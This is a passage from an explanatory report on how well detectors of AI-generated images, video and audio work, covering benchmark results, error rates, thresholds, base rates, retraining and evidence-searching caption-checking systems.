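Koutlis and Papadopoulos trained RINE on real and GAN-generated pictures of cars, cats, chairs and horses. It averaged 91.5% accuracy on 20 test sets, most of them from other generators. Without the intermediate blocks, accuracy fell to 82.5%. But on newer commercial generators, RINE did worse than guessing, with 34% accuracy on Midjourney and 21% on DALL-E 3. Training on images from a latent diffusion model raised accuracy to 92% on Midjourney, but only to 47% on DALL-E 3.

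A detector that performs worse than chance has learned a misleading cue. Guillaro and colleagues found that RINE's scores for DALL-E 3 images could move from "real" to "fake" depending on which collection of photographs the images imitated. They attribute this to biases in the training data. Researchers often store synthetic images in a lossless format such as PNG, while their real photographs are usually JPEGs, so a classifier can lower its loss by recognising JPEG compression. Differences in image size or subject matter offer similar shortcuts.

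B-Free removes these shortcuts by making each training fake from a real photograph. Guillaro and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to regenerate 51,517 photographs without changing what they showed, so the main remaining difference was the trace of generation. They also made versions with one object replaced, making six fakes per photograph in total. The detector examines 504 × 504 pixel crops at their original resolution and averages their scores if the image is larger.

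The table shows how the training fakes affected the results. Accuracy is balanced, meaning it is the average of the accuracies on real and synthetic images.

| Training fakes | AUC | Balanced accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Generated from descriptions of the photographs | 0.935 | 61.9% |
| Regenerated from the photographs | 0.947 | 81.4% |
| The same, with replaced objects and extra distortions | 0.993 | 96.4% |

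Between the first two rows, the AUC barely changes but accuracy rises by almost 20 percentage points. The first detector already ranked most synthetic images above real ones, but many of its scores were on the wrong side of the 0.5 threshold. Better training data mainly corrected this.

When Guillaro and colleagues retrained RINE on their images, its accuracy rose from 65% to 83%. They conclude that careful data selection can matter more than complex algorithms, but their results show that the training method matters too. B-Free's accuracy was 95.2% when they trained the whole network and 68.5% when they trained only the final layer of its encoder on the same images.

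Karageorgiou, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2025) argue in *Any-Resolution AI-Generated Image Detection by Spectral Learning* that each generator leaves different traces, while the frequency patterns of real photographs change only slowly, as camera technology develops. Their detector, SPAI, therefore uses a frozen encoder that was trained to fill in missing frequencies using only real images. SPAI splits a new image into a coarse version and a fine version, encodes both along with the original, and measures how similar the three encodings are. The encodings of a real photograph should be more alike than those of a generated image, because the encoder has learned how coarse and fine patterns normally go together in real photographs.

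To keep fine detail, SPAI cuts the image into patches of 224 × 224 pixels and learns how much weight to give each one. Its average AUC across 13 generators was 0.91, compared with 0.86 for RINE. SPAI's average fell to 0.83 without the patch weighting and to 0.53 without the encoder's earlier frequency training, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. RINE did better on some generators, such as Flux, but it scored 0.39 on Stable Diffusion 3, where SPAI scored 0.76.

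SPAI depends more on known generators than its main idea suggests. Its encoder was trained only on real images, but the layers that turn the similarities into a score were trained on 180,000 real images and 180,000 synthetic ones made by a single latent diffusion model.

### Finding the altered part

Most detectors return only a score, without the evidence behind it, as *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) notes. Localisation instead marks which part of a picture someone changed, often as a coloured map. This would help in cases like the soldiers and flags inserted into footage of Ukrainian settlements.

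Older methods for locating edits in an image look for a region that doesn't match its surroundings. A pasted object may have different lighting or noise, lack the camera's sensor noise pattern (PRNU), or show signs of a different compression history. Newer methods train a network on edited images and masks that mark the changed pixels.

AI editing makes the problem harder because many tools pass the whole picture through an encoder and decoder, even to change a small part. Nebioglu and colleagues found that detectors mostly responded to the trace this leaves across the image, not to the new content. One detector flagged 91% of real photographs that had been passed through an encoder and decoder but not otherwise edited. A detector can therefore correctly flag a picture as processed by AI software without identifying what changed or whether anything important changed.

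The median edit in their collection covered about 4% of the picture. Training with masks helped somewhat, but detecting such small edits reliably is still an open problem. SPAI's patch weights can also produce a map, which in one case highlighted a hand with six fingers. But the map shows which patches influenced the score, and those aren't necessarily the patches that were altered.

### Video

The simplest video detector scores individual frames and averages the results. This misses evidence that appears only over time, such as a flickering outline around a face, or an object that changes shape after someone walks in front of it. BitMind's general video detector also compares features across groups of three, five and seven neighbouring frames. For videos of people, the company uses a second detector that crops each frame to the face and includes V-JEPA 2, an encoder that represents motion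 directly.

Processing every frame takes a lot of computation, so detectors usually analyze only a sample. BitMind's standard setting uses about 16 frames, which is less than 1% of the 1,800 in a one-minute video at 30 frames per second. It can therefore miss an alteration that appears only briefly, as many of the inserted soldiers and flags do. BitMind also has a slower setting that covers the clip with overlapping windows.

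Detectors can also compare mouth movements with the soundtrack over time, since sounds such as *p*, *b* and *m* require closed lips. A mismatch may reveal a replaced soundtrack, but dubbing and transmission delays cause mismatches too. Developers also train lip-sync models to match mouth movements to sound, so a good fake may pass. The check doesn't work for voice-overs, where the speaker is off screen. Pagon and colleagues cite RealForensics, a detector that was first trained on real videos of talking faces and was then better at detecting unfamiliar manipulations.

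Video detectors' performance also depends on which generators are in their training data. Pagon and colleagues trained their video classifier on real clips and on fakes from one generator, Open-Sora. The classifier's AUC was a perfect 1.00 on new clips from Open-Sora but only 0.63 on clips from Wan, Alibaba's generator.

### Audio

An audio detector can start from a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each frequency is at each moment. A neural network processes the chart much like an image, searching for patterns such as unnaturally smooth high frequencies or abrupt changes between sounds. Phone lines and messaging apps often discard high frequencies, which may remove some of this evidence.

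Another method uses a speech encoder that has learned from large amounts of unlabelled speech. Pagon and colleagues froze one called XLS-R and trained a simple classifier on up to four seconds of each recording. They tested the classifier on data from ASVspoof, a series of competitions that began in 2015 to protect systems that recognise people by their voices. The 2019 edition, which became a standard test of synthetic and converted speech, supplied 2,580 genuine and 22,800 fake recordings for training, with separate recordings for the final test.

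ASVspoof uses the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the percentage of fakes the detector misses equals the percentage of real recordings it wrongly flags. The XLS-R classifier scored 4.8%, close to the 4.0% of the best single system in 2019. Pagon and colleagues then tested the method on English speech from 84 generators in a newer collection. It caught 89% of the fakes on average, but only 39% of those from Deepgram and 48% from Kyutai. This collection contains no real speech, so the test doesn't measure how often the classifier wrongly flags a real voice.

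### Judging by what the picture shows

A vision-language model can detect that a scene is unlikely. Chrysidis and colleagues asked three such models to label images from X as "AI" or "real" from the image alone. One image showed the pope with a rainbow flag. The detectors RINE, B-Free and SPAI all missed it, probably because its pixels had few strong traces of generation, but the vision-language models identified it as AI-generated.

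The opposite happened with an ordinary scene containing a figure meant to be former US president Joe Biden: the specialised detectors flagged it, but the vision-language models classified it as real. The picture contains nothing strange for a model to detect unless it recognises Biden. Most systems of both kinds failed on an image that resembled a worn historical photograph. These explanations are based on a few examples examined afterwards, and a popular fake may also have appeared in a model's training data.

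Judging news images by how plausible their content is can lead a detector to miss believable fakes and flag real but unlikely events. A generated picture of an airport burning during a war, for example, shows something that could easily have happened. A model can also give reasons that a fact-checker can test, such as a misspelled shop sign in the image. But the model may have come up with a plausible explanation after choosing its answer, so its reasons aren't a reliable record of how it reached that answer.

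### New generators and degraded copies

Ding and colleagues tested 15 published detectors on images from 26 generators, all from 2025 or 2026. Most were about 50% accurate. AIDE, SAFE and BSF each caught at most 0.2% of the synthetic images and labeled almost every real image as real. Changing the threshold would have helped little, because most of the detectors were little better than chance at ranking synthetic images above real ones.

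When a detector fails on a new generator, the main cause is that it learned the traces in its training data, which the new generator may not produce. *Do Transformations Reveal the Truth?* (2026) explains that diffusion models don't share the enlargement process of GANs, so detectors built on GAN traces do much worse on diffusion images. Among newer generators, *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025) found that a detector trained on one decoder's trace worked on generators that use that decoder but struggled on others.

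Compression may explain part of Ding and colleagues' result. They saved every image as a JPEG, and a detector that had learned to associate JPEGs with real photographs would classify nearly every image as real, as those three detectors did.

Retraining helps, but the benefit may not carry over to other images. Training AIDE on 12,660 of the new images raised its accuracy from 50% to 87%. On DailyBench, another recent collection, the retrained AIDE fell back to 52% and wrongly flagged 79% of the real images. MAFDNet's accuracy fell from 88.5% on the original test to 70% on DailyBench. Guillaro and colleagues expect B-Free to fail as well if future generators work completely differently.

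BitMind tries to keep up with new generators through a continuous competition in which some participants supply new fakes and others submit detectors. Newer versions raised its AUC from 0.84 to 0.90 on images from generators missing from an older version's training data. This shows that fresh data helps, though each version starts to become outdated as soon as its training ends.

Ordinary copying can also erase the high-frequency patterns that detectors use. JPEG compression discards fine detail that people hardly notice, and shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels. A screenshot may rescale the picture and compress it again. Developers therefore include blurred, noisy and compressed images in training, but this only partly solves the problem. When Koutlis and Papadopoulos applied a random mixture of blurring, cropping, compression and noise to the test images, RINE's accuracy fell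 from 91.5% to 82.7%. Training on more kinds of distortion doesn't always help. Adding compression in WebP, a common image format on websites, to SPAI's training lowered its AUC slightly.

People can also deliberately alter a synthetic file so that detectors miss it.

Karageorgiou and colleagues show two viral AI images that the detector SPAI recognised in early copies but missed in later copies that had passed through another medium, such as a screenshot. If copying has erased the trace, no detector that relies on the pixels alone can recover it. A low score for a small, heavily compressed copy is therefore poor evidence that the image is authentic. Fact-checkers should look for the earliest and largest version before running a detector, as they would when tracing the source of a real photograph.

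## How detectors perform on material in circulation

Detectors that do very well on research datasets often fail on deepfakes from social media. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2025) collected images, video and audio that had circulated in 2024. Leading open-source detectors had an AUC 45% to 50% lower on this material than on earlier benchmarks. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so a detector whose nearly perfect score falls by half performs at about the level of chance.

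Commercial detectors did much better than open-source models used without further training. According to Miyachi and Uys, the best commercial detector reached an AUC of 0.90 on images and 0.79 on video, compared with 0.56 and 0.63 for the best open-source models. No commercial detector reached 90% accuracy. These results describe the detectors and deepfakes of 2024, and both have changed a lot since then.

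### Images from X

Chrysidis and colleagues ran a larger test on images from CONVEX, their collection of X posts with Community Notes. They used all 10,866 images from 2023 to 2025 that they had labelled AI-generated and, as authentic examples, an equal number of miscaptioned images from the same years. They tested SPAI, RINE, B-Free and three vision-language models without retraining them.

| Model | Type | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy |
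|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAI | Detector | 41.5% | 24.7% | 58.3% |
| RINE | Detector | 52.8% | 30.5% | 61.0% |
| B-Free | Detector | 52.7% | 27.8% | 62.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Vision-language model | 52.3% | 21.2% | 65.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Vision-language model | 70.2% | 31.0% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Vision-language model | 55.0% | 15.1% | 69.9% |

Half the images in this test are AI-generated, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Gemma 3 and GPT-5-mini have almost the same accuracy. GPT-5-mini misses 45% of the AI-generated images, while Gemma 3 misses fewer but flags nearly a third of the authentic ones as AI-generated.

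The models also caught far fewer of the newer AI images, as their true positive rates show.

| Model | Early 2023 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| RINE | 74.7% | 39.3% |
| B-Free | 70.7% | 41.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.2% | 62.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 61.1% | 45.7% |

False positive rates changed much less. RINE's accuracy in the second half of 2025 was 54%. If that period had about as many authentic images as AI-generated ones, RINE flagged roughly 31% of the authentic images and 39% of the AI-generated ones, so its result was very weak evidence of whether an image was AI-generated.

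Some of the apparent errors come from the labels, since Chrysidis and colleagues found that about 9% of the AI labels and 8% of the miscaptioned labels were wrong. If all of these images belonged in the opposite class and were otherwise typical of it, GPT-5-mini's true positive rate would be about 59% and its false positive rate about 11%, which is only somewhat better. The comparison may also slightly favour Gemma 3, because the researchers used it to help label the images, although it could read the notes while labelling.

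None of the six models is among the strongest of 2026. The detectors were trained on images from older generators, and GPT-5-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast were built to be cheap and quick. The test shows how a detector performs when people keep using it without updating it, but not how well the best current system would do on the same images.

### How often a flag is right

Half of the images in the CONVEX test were AI-generated, compared with 16.3% of the full image collection. The table applies GPT-5-mini's error rates to 1,000 images with that lower share.

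| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Synthetic** | 90 | 73 | 163 |
| **Other** | 126 | 711 | 837 |

Of the 216 flagged images, 90 are synthetic, so about 42% of the flags are correct, compared with 79% on the evenly split test.

The calculation is easier to repeat in terms of odds:

odds after a flag = odds before the flag × true positive rate / false positive rate

When 16.3% of the images are synthetic and the model flags 55% of the synthetic images and 15.06% of the real ones, a flagged image has a 42% chance of being synthetic. An image that the model doesn't flag still has a 9% chance. If only 1% of the images were synthetic, a flagged image would have less than a 4% chance of being synthetic.

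The 16.3% share comes from posts that X users had already considered misleading, so it is probably too high for an ordinary feed. A fact-checker who runs a detector only on suspicious-looking pictures might see a higher share, and could then trust the detector's flags more. The other 837 images include edited ones, which the detector test left out. The model may flag those more often than untouched photographs.

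A stricter threshold can make flags much more reliable. Miyachi and Uys report that BitMind's image detector caught 58% of the synthetic images in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* at a threshold that flagged 1% of the authentic ones. At the same rates, it would correctly flag about 95 of the 1,000 images above and wrongly flag eight, so 92% of its flags would be correct. It would also miss 42% of the synthetic images, so a fact-checker couldn't assume that an unflagged image was authentic.

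### Newer detectors and badly chosen thresholds

In July 2026, *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) compared five commercial services, seven vision-language models and 24 open-source detectors on the same 100 images. The researchers chose the images to be difficult, and 79 were fake. The images included face swaps, frames from generated videos, and real photographs edited with AI on a phone, and 78 measured no more than 256 pixels on the longer side.

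The table gives a selection of the results, with each system at its default threshold.

| System | Type | Fakes caught | Real images flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | Commercial | 99% | 14% | 0.98 |
| Reality Defender | Commercial | 84% | 10% | 0.89 |
| Gemini | Vision-language model | 52% | 5% | 0.70 |
| TruthScan | Commercial | 35% | 0% | 0.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Vision-language model | 35% | 0% | 0.79 |
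| DRCT | Open-source | 35% | 10% | 0.87 |
| Hive | Commercial | 30% | 0% | 0.90 |
| RINE | Open-source | 23% | 5% | 0.74 |
| GLM-5.2 | Vision-language model | 90% | 100% | 0.47 |

GLM-5.2 shows why accuracy is a poor measure here. Its accuracy was 71%, higher than Gemini's 61%, although it called every real image fake. A program that labelled all 100 images fake would have been 79% accurate. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore ranked the systems by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

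MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is calculated from the numbers of true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about 0. A detector that gives every image the same answer is also scored as 0. The median MCC was 0.32 for commercial services, 0.20 for vision-language models and 0.06 for open-source detectors.

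The type of system is only a rough guide, though. TruthScan, Hive and DRCT had high AUCs, meaning they ranked most fakes above most real images, but they missed about two-thirds of the fakes because their default thresholds were too strict for these images. A user who could lower the threshold would catch many more. To choose the new threshold, the user would need a set of images that resembles their own material and is already known to be real or fake, and few journalists have one.

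The 21 real images are too few to measure false positive rates precisely. Neural Defend's 14% rate comes from three images, and its true rate on similar images could plausibly be from 5% to 35%. Across that range, if 163 of every 1,000 images were synthetic, between 35% and 80% of the images it flagged would be synthetic. A system that flagged none of the 21 could still have a false positive rate above 10%. Deshmukh and colleagues present the benchmark as a stress test, not an estimate of accuracy in normal use.

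RINE's error rates carried over poorly from one test to another. It flagged 31% of authentic images in CONVEX but only 5% here, where it also caught less than half the share of fakes that it caught in CONVEX. The two teams used different images and cut-offs, so neither test's results predict the rates a newsroom would see.

### Authentic and edited photographs

Wrongly flagging a real news photograph can be worse than missing a fake, because it gives people an apparently scientific reason to reject good evidence. In *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) tested five tools for this error on behalf of NewsGuard. They used 15 authentic images related to the war between the United States and Iran, from sources such as Reuters, the Associated Press and Google Earth.

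The researchers also made two altered versions of each image with ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok. For the light edit, they asked for better lighting and a blurred background. For the heavy edit, they asked for something that changed the meaning, such as a missile hitting a ship. The table shows how often each detector rated an image at least 50% likely to be AI-generated.

| Tool | Authentic | Lightly edited | Heavily edited |
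|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 40% | 93% | 80% |
| ZeroGPT | 20% | 80% | 93% |
| AI or Not | 7% | 87% | 100% |
| Hive | 0% | 27% | 60% or 73% |
| Sightengine | 0% | 27% | 33% |

Hive has two values for heavy edits because the article reports its result as both nine of 15 images (60%) and 73.33%.

Across the five tools, 10 of the 75 verdicts on authentic images (13.33%) were wrong. ScamAI made six of the ten errors, while Hive and Sightengine made none. However, 15 images per tool are too few to show that Hive and Sightengine have low false positive rates. A tool with a false positive rate of 10% would have about a one-in-five chance of getting all 15 right.

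Hive and Sightengine avoided false alarms partly because they seldom flagged anything, and they also did worst on the heavy edits. AI or Not performs best if light edits should count as AI-generated, but its 87% would mislead a reader who wants to know whether the event happened. An AI tool can leave traces across a whole picture even when it changes very little, as the previous section explained.

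Checking an image with several tools doesn't reliably establish whether it is authentic. At least one of the five tools disagreed with the others on 35 of the 45 images. Anyone who treated an image as fake whenever any tool flagged it would have rejected at least six of the 15 authentic photographs. Someone who wanted to discredit a real picture could try tools until one flagged it as fake.

Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu posted a video of himself in a café after rumours that an Iranian missile had killed or maimed him. Users on X shared a result from the detector Hive that gave the video a 96.9% probability of being AI-generated, and some claimed this proved he was dead. Other pictures from the same café confirmed that the video was authentic. Blachez and colleagues think a filter or light edit that slightly blurred the background probably caused the result.

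For *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026), The New York Times tested more than a dozen detectors and chatbots in over 1,000 scans and found that they did better on real images than on fakes. Many recognised a simple picture of two people laughing as AI-generated, although ChatGPT failed to do so moments after making it. The tools had more trouble with a generated image of a seaside port. NewsGuard's results for authentic images were less reassuring, perhaps because the tools were different or because of the war photographs themselves. ZeroGPT's chief executive told NewsGuard that blur, high contrast and unusual lighting can cause false flags, and that news pictures from conflict zones often have several of these features.

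Detectors did poorly on altered photographs in both tests. The White House posted an AI-altered picture of a woman after her arrest in Minneapolis, and most of the detectors The New York Times tried rated it as real. Miyachi and Uys found a possible reason when they tested BitMind's detector on pictures with one region filled in by AI. For four of the generators used to fill in the region, the detector caught only 41% to 53% of the pictures at its default threshold, yet its AUC was about 0.98 or higher. It was picking up some evidence of the change, but the unaltered part of the picture kept the overall score too low.

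### Cloned and synthetic speech

The tools in The New York Times' test performed best on audio. Seven of them could check it, and the best two, from Sensity and Resemble AI, identified generated voices and music even after heavy alteration. They also recognised the real voices as real. In earlier experiments, people could barely tell cloned voices from real ones, so good detectors could help most with speech.

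Podonos, a company that evaluates voice AI, has tested many more systems. In its *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark*, the company says that detector vendors typically advertise accuracy of around 99%, but that each vendor chooses its own test set. Podonos scores every system on the same 4,524 English clips, half of them real, and keeps the correct answers private.

The second release, Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, covered 16 systems in June 2026. Four commercial systems were more than 95% accurate. Resemble AI led with 98%, missing 1.4% of the fakes and flagging 2.5% of the real clips as fake. By October, Podonos had tested 28 systems. Thirteen exceeded 95% accuracy, and Neural Defend led with 99.93%.

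Detectors that anyone can download did far worse. All nine in the June release scored between 47.6% and 62.9%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. One labelled every clip fake, and three missed more than 90% of the fakes. Even models trained on the recent ASVspoof 5 collection did badly.

*Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026) reproduces the October results, which covered 11 downloadable systems, including those nine. The other two scored about 70% and 96%, so a downloadable model can work well. The paper comes from Neural Defend, so its assessment of the company's product deserves caution, but its scores for the nine weak systems match those that Podonos published in June.

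High scores on this benchmark may overstate performance on suspicious recordings from social media. According to Selvarajan and colleagues, the real clips come from three public collections of English speech, which developers may also have used for training. A detector could then learn to recognise those collections rather than real speech in general. Podonos has prepared versions that imitate phone calls but has not published results for them. Vendors now also run their own systems and send in the predictions, so Podonos can check the predictions but not exactly how a vendor produced them.

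Resemble AI scored a similar accuracy of 96.7% on a separate leaderboard, DFBench, but wrongly flagged 5.6% of real speech as fake. A detector's performance in one medium is also a poor guide to its performance in another. Reality Defender came second on the images in VendorBench-100, but it flagged 54% of the real speech in Podonos's test as fake.

In *AUDDT*, Zhu, Guimarães and colleagues (2025) brought together 28 datasets and found that a standard audio detector did worse on everyday recordings and unfamiliar languages. It also mistook some harmless processing for fakery. A tool that is 98% accurate on clean English recordings may therefore be much less reliable on a compressed voice message in Hausa.

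### What a benchmark score measures

The same detector can score almost perfectly on one test and much worse on another. BitMind's image detector had an AUC of 0.9999 on GenImage, an older research benchmark, but 0.915 on the circulating images in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of authentic images, it caught 99.9% of the fakes in GenImage but 58% of those in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*.

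Testing detectors on circulating material is more realistic, but the labels are less certain because researchers have to rely on fact checks, notes or their own inspection to decide which items are synthetic. The most convincing fakes may be missing, which would make detectors look better than they are. Researchers who generate the fakes themselves know the labels but must guess what will circulate and how the files will change as they spread.

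The Microsoft-Northwestern-WITNESS benchmark takes the second approach. In *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (2025), Roca, Postiglione and colleagues describe more than 50,000 images, videos and audio files that they generated. Microsoft's page for the benchmark, last updated in spring 2026, permits its use for evaluation but not for training, because a developer who trains on the test items can get a high score without improving the detector's performance on anything else. A large, varied set like this can show which generators' output a detector misses, but not how often the detector would be right in a newsroom.

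A competition in 2026 tried to make generated test images behave more like circulating ones. Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026), in *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, describe a dataset of 108,750 real and 185,750 synthetic images from 42 generators. The design addresses three common weaknesses of benchmarks:

- **Shortcuts:** The organisers wrote the requests for the generators from descriptions of the real images, so both groups show similar things. They also matched image sizes, shapes and JPEG quality.
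- **Familiar generators:** The training set covered 20 open-source generators. The organisers kept most of the best open models, and commercial ones such as Nano Banana, for the later stages.
- **Clean files:** Half of the validation and test images went through one to five distortions in a row, such as blur, noise and compression. There were 36 kinds in all, including attempts to erase watermarks, and each stage used a different set.

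The competition had 511 registrants, and 20 teams submitted valid final solutions. The main score was the AUC on the distorted images. The AUC does not depend on a single threshold, so it avoids rewarding a lucky one. But it also does not penalize a badly set threshold, the problem that made several strong detectors in VendorBench-100 miss most fakes.

Robustness can also require a lot of computing power. The Ant International team's system combined two models with 7 billion parameters each and processed about two images per second on a data-centre chip, using 78 gigabytes of memory. That is fast enough for a fact-checker with one disputed photograph, but screening every upload to a large platform this way would require an enormous number of chips.

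*Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (2026) describes a related competition with 337 participants and 57 final submissions. Participants didn't know which distortions the test would contain and had 24 hours to process the unlabelled files. The organisers then scored the best entries on a second, private test set to check whether they had adapted too closely to the first. The best methods here also relied on large general models, combinations of models and training on damaged images.

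Even well-designed tests may include many generators that are easy for the same reason. Pagon and colleagues looked into this with their general-purpose encoders. They represented each generator's output as a cloud of points and measured its distance from the real and fake examples in the training data:

margin = distance to the real examples − distance to the nearest fake examples

A positive margin means the new fakes resemble fakes in the classifier's training data. Across images, video and audio, this margin was the most consistent predictor of how easily a simple classifier detected a generator's fakes. On video, the classifier detected fakes from SEINE and Pyramid-Flow almost perfectly, although it had not been trained on fakes from either generator. Its AUC was only 0.66 for Pika and 0.70 for Luma.

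A detector's high average score on a benchmark can come from many generators that closely resemble those in its training data. Adding more similar generators makes the benchmark larger but not a better test of how a detector will handle something new. Separate scores for each generator are more useful, especially the lowest scores, because people who want to fool a detector can choose which generator to use.

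### Does regular retraining close the gap?

If detectors fail because they learned from old fakes, it should help to keep retraining them, and several results support this. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, the best open-source video model improved from an AUC of 0.63 to 0.82 after retraining on part of the collection. The best retrained image model reached only 0.73.

Retraining can also prepare a detector for damaged files. For *On Deepfake Voice Detection*, Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues (2025) added the effects of phone calls and similar channels to their training recordings. They report that this improved accuracy by 57% on a real-world benchmark and that realistic data mattered more than a larger model.

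The most thorough test of continual updating is Miyachi and Uys's July 2026 evaluation of BitMind's system. They compared versions from November 2025, January 2026 and April 2026 on fixed sets of media from recent generators. Performance improved on images, as described earlier, and on video, where the set included clips from Sora 2 and Veo 3.1. The AUC on video rose from 0.864 to 0.904 to 0.936 across the three versions.

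Only the November version's training data lacked the test generators. The later versions had trained on other media from the same families of generators, so the gains show how much the system improves on known generators, without showing that it can detect media from new ones. The detectors' design may also have changed between versions, and Miyachi and Uys did not isolate the effect of newer data.

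They also tested the April version on media that participants in BitMind's competition generated in late June and early July, after its training ended. It caught 92% of 16,068 images and 80% of 17,039 videos, with little change over the three weeks. This is good evidence that the detector remained useful for at least a couple of months. But the set contained no authentic media, so the test couldn't measure false alarms. The fakes also came from the same competition that supplies the system's training data.

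Results on circulating video are worse. At the same default threshold, BitMind's April 2026 detector caught 58% of the fake clips in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* and wrongly flagged 14% of the real ones. Those clips were about two years old, so generators newer than the detector's training data can't explain its failures. The collection includes kinds of manipulation that differ from the competition's generated clips, and copying may have removed some of the traces.

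Retraining therefore addresses only part of the gap. It helps with new generators once developers have examples of their output, and it can help with kinds of damage that developers know to include in the training data. It doesn't help when copying has erased the traces. Retraining also involves a delay. BitMind's tested versions were two to three months apart, and a false video can spread within hours of an event.

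The results come from a company that tested its own product and has an obvious interest in showing that constant updates are worth paying for. However, Miyachi and Uys publish unfavourable results and make their evaluation software public. A more independent test would run each new version of several detectors on that month's posts from X, including many authentic images, before the developers had seen them.

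### What journalists need from a detector

WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights, has proposed a broader way to judge detection tools in *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection*. The benchmark, TRIED ("Truly Innovative and Effective AI Detection"), is based on cases sent to WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which helps journalists and fact-checkers get suspicious media analysed, and on consultations with journalists, fact-checkers and technologists around the world.

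TRIED is a framework for evaluating tools and doesn't rank them by accuracy. It covers whether a tool works on real cases, whether users can understand its results, whether people with few resources can access it, and whether it performs fairly across languages, cultures and groups of people. A detector could do very well on clean English speech and still fail most of these criteria.

The tests above suggest how a tool could meet some of the criteria. To be useful on real cases, it should come with error rates for small, compressed files and for authentic news photographs, preferably measured by someone other than the vendor. To show that it works fairly across languages, it should have separate results for each one, because an average can hide a serious failure. An understandable result would distinguish a picture brightened with AI from one with an added missile, and would show which part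 had changed. The tool should also return "not enough evidence" when a copy is too poor to judge.

Explaining the score would also help, because readers will probably take "96.9% likely to be AI-generated" as the chance that the video is fake. But the detector's calculation doesn't include the other pictures from Netanyahu's café or how common fakes are among similar videos.

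## Checking the claim rather than the pixels

A caption can give a false city, date or name that the image doesn't show, so software that checks captions has to compare the image with information outside the file. Early systems used only the accompanying text. Newer ones also search the web, much as fact-checkers do when they trace a reused photograph.

### Matching pictures with captions

*COSMOS* (Aneja, Bregler and Nießner, 2021) was an early attempt to detect out-of-context images automatically. The system takes a picture with two captions from different sources. A neural network matches each caption to objects in the picture, and if both captions describe the same object but differ in meaning, the software flags a conflict. The network learned by distinguishing the real captions of ordinary news pictures from randomly chosen ones, so nobody had to label examples of misinformation. But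 the method needs a second caption, and a conflict doesn't show which caption is false.

Other detectors learn from mismatched pairs of captions and photographs, which *NewsCLIPpings* (Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach, 2021) produced automatically. The software took a genuine news caption and searched an archive for a different photograph that would suit it. For a caption about a Pakistani army helicopter evacuating flood survivors from a field, it found a photograph of other flood victims wading through a field towards a boat. The collection contains 988,283 pairs.

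One way to measure how well a picture suits a caption is with the encoder CLIP, which turns the picture into a list of numbers *a* and the caption into a list *b*. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Real lists have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the problem. Suppose a picture of a flooded field is represented by (0.6, 0.8). The true caption, placing it in Pakistan, is (0.8, 0.6), and a false caption placing it in India is (0.7, 0.7). The true caption scores 0.96 and the false one 0.99. A caption about a football match, at (1, 0), scores 0.6. A threshold of 0.8 would reject the football caption and accept both flood captions.

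Ma and colleagues found that false captions on X rarely misdescribe what the picture shows. A plausible false caption passes as true because it matches the picture about as well as the true caption does.

Some models did well in tests without comparing the picture and caption. *VERITE* (Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues, 2023) showed that on the COSMOS benchmark, a model given only the picture or only the caption could outperform models given both. It had presumably learned that false captions tend to use certain wording. VERITE's roughly 1,000 pairs prevent this by using each picture and each caption twice, once in a true pair and once in a misleading one, so that neither alone predicts the answer. When the researchers removed this balancing, some of the bias returned.

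### From a claim to a verdict

Evidence-based systems use a language model to choose searches and read the results. *Fact or Fake?* (Sagar, Bennamoun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph whose caption describes George W. Bush, then governor of Texas, watching election returns with his father on 7 November 2000. Though details vary, most systems follow steps like these.

1. The system splits the pair into smaller questions. Did Bush watch the returns with his father that night, and could this picture show it?
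2. It searches by text and by image. In the system that Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe in *RAMA*, a language model writes a query, receives ten results, opens the pages and keeps only information it doesn't already have. The agent that Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *EviScene* can also run a reverse image search on the whole picture or on a part of it.
3. It extracts the place, date and people from the pages and compares them with the picture. A page about the right person may concern the wrong year, so Wang and colleagues' agent also reads signs in the image and compares the image with reference photographs.
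4. It weighs the evidence. Sagar and colleagues have one language model argue that the pair is false and another that it is true. Repeating old evidence lowers a debater's confidence score. RAMA instead has three vision-language models vote.
5. It gives a verdict with reasons. For the Bush photograph, archived news descriptions and stock-image records confirmed the event, date and place, and a judge model ruled the pair real.

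The system also has to decide when to stop searching. Sagar and colleagues' software tries several sequences of tool calls, extends the promising ones and gives each sequence two scores between 0 and 1. The first, S<sub>T</sub>, rewards long, varied and coherent searches. The second, S<sub>C</sub>, is a language model's rating of how strong the evidence is. The search can stop early once

S<sub>T</sub> × S<sub>C</sub> ≥ θ

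where θ is a threshold. Suppose that it is 0.6. A varied search with scores of 0.8 and 0.9 gives 0.72, which is enough. A single lookup with scores of 0.4 and 0.9 gives only 0.36, so the search continues despite the high confidence. Neither score measures truth, and both could be high after the system had read six websites that repeat the same error.

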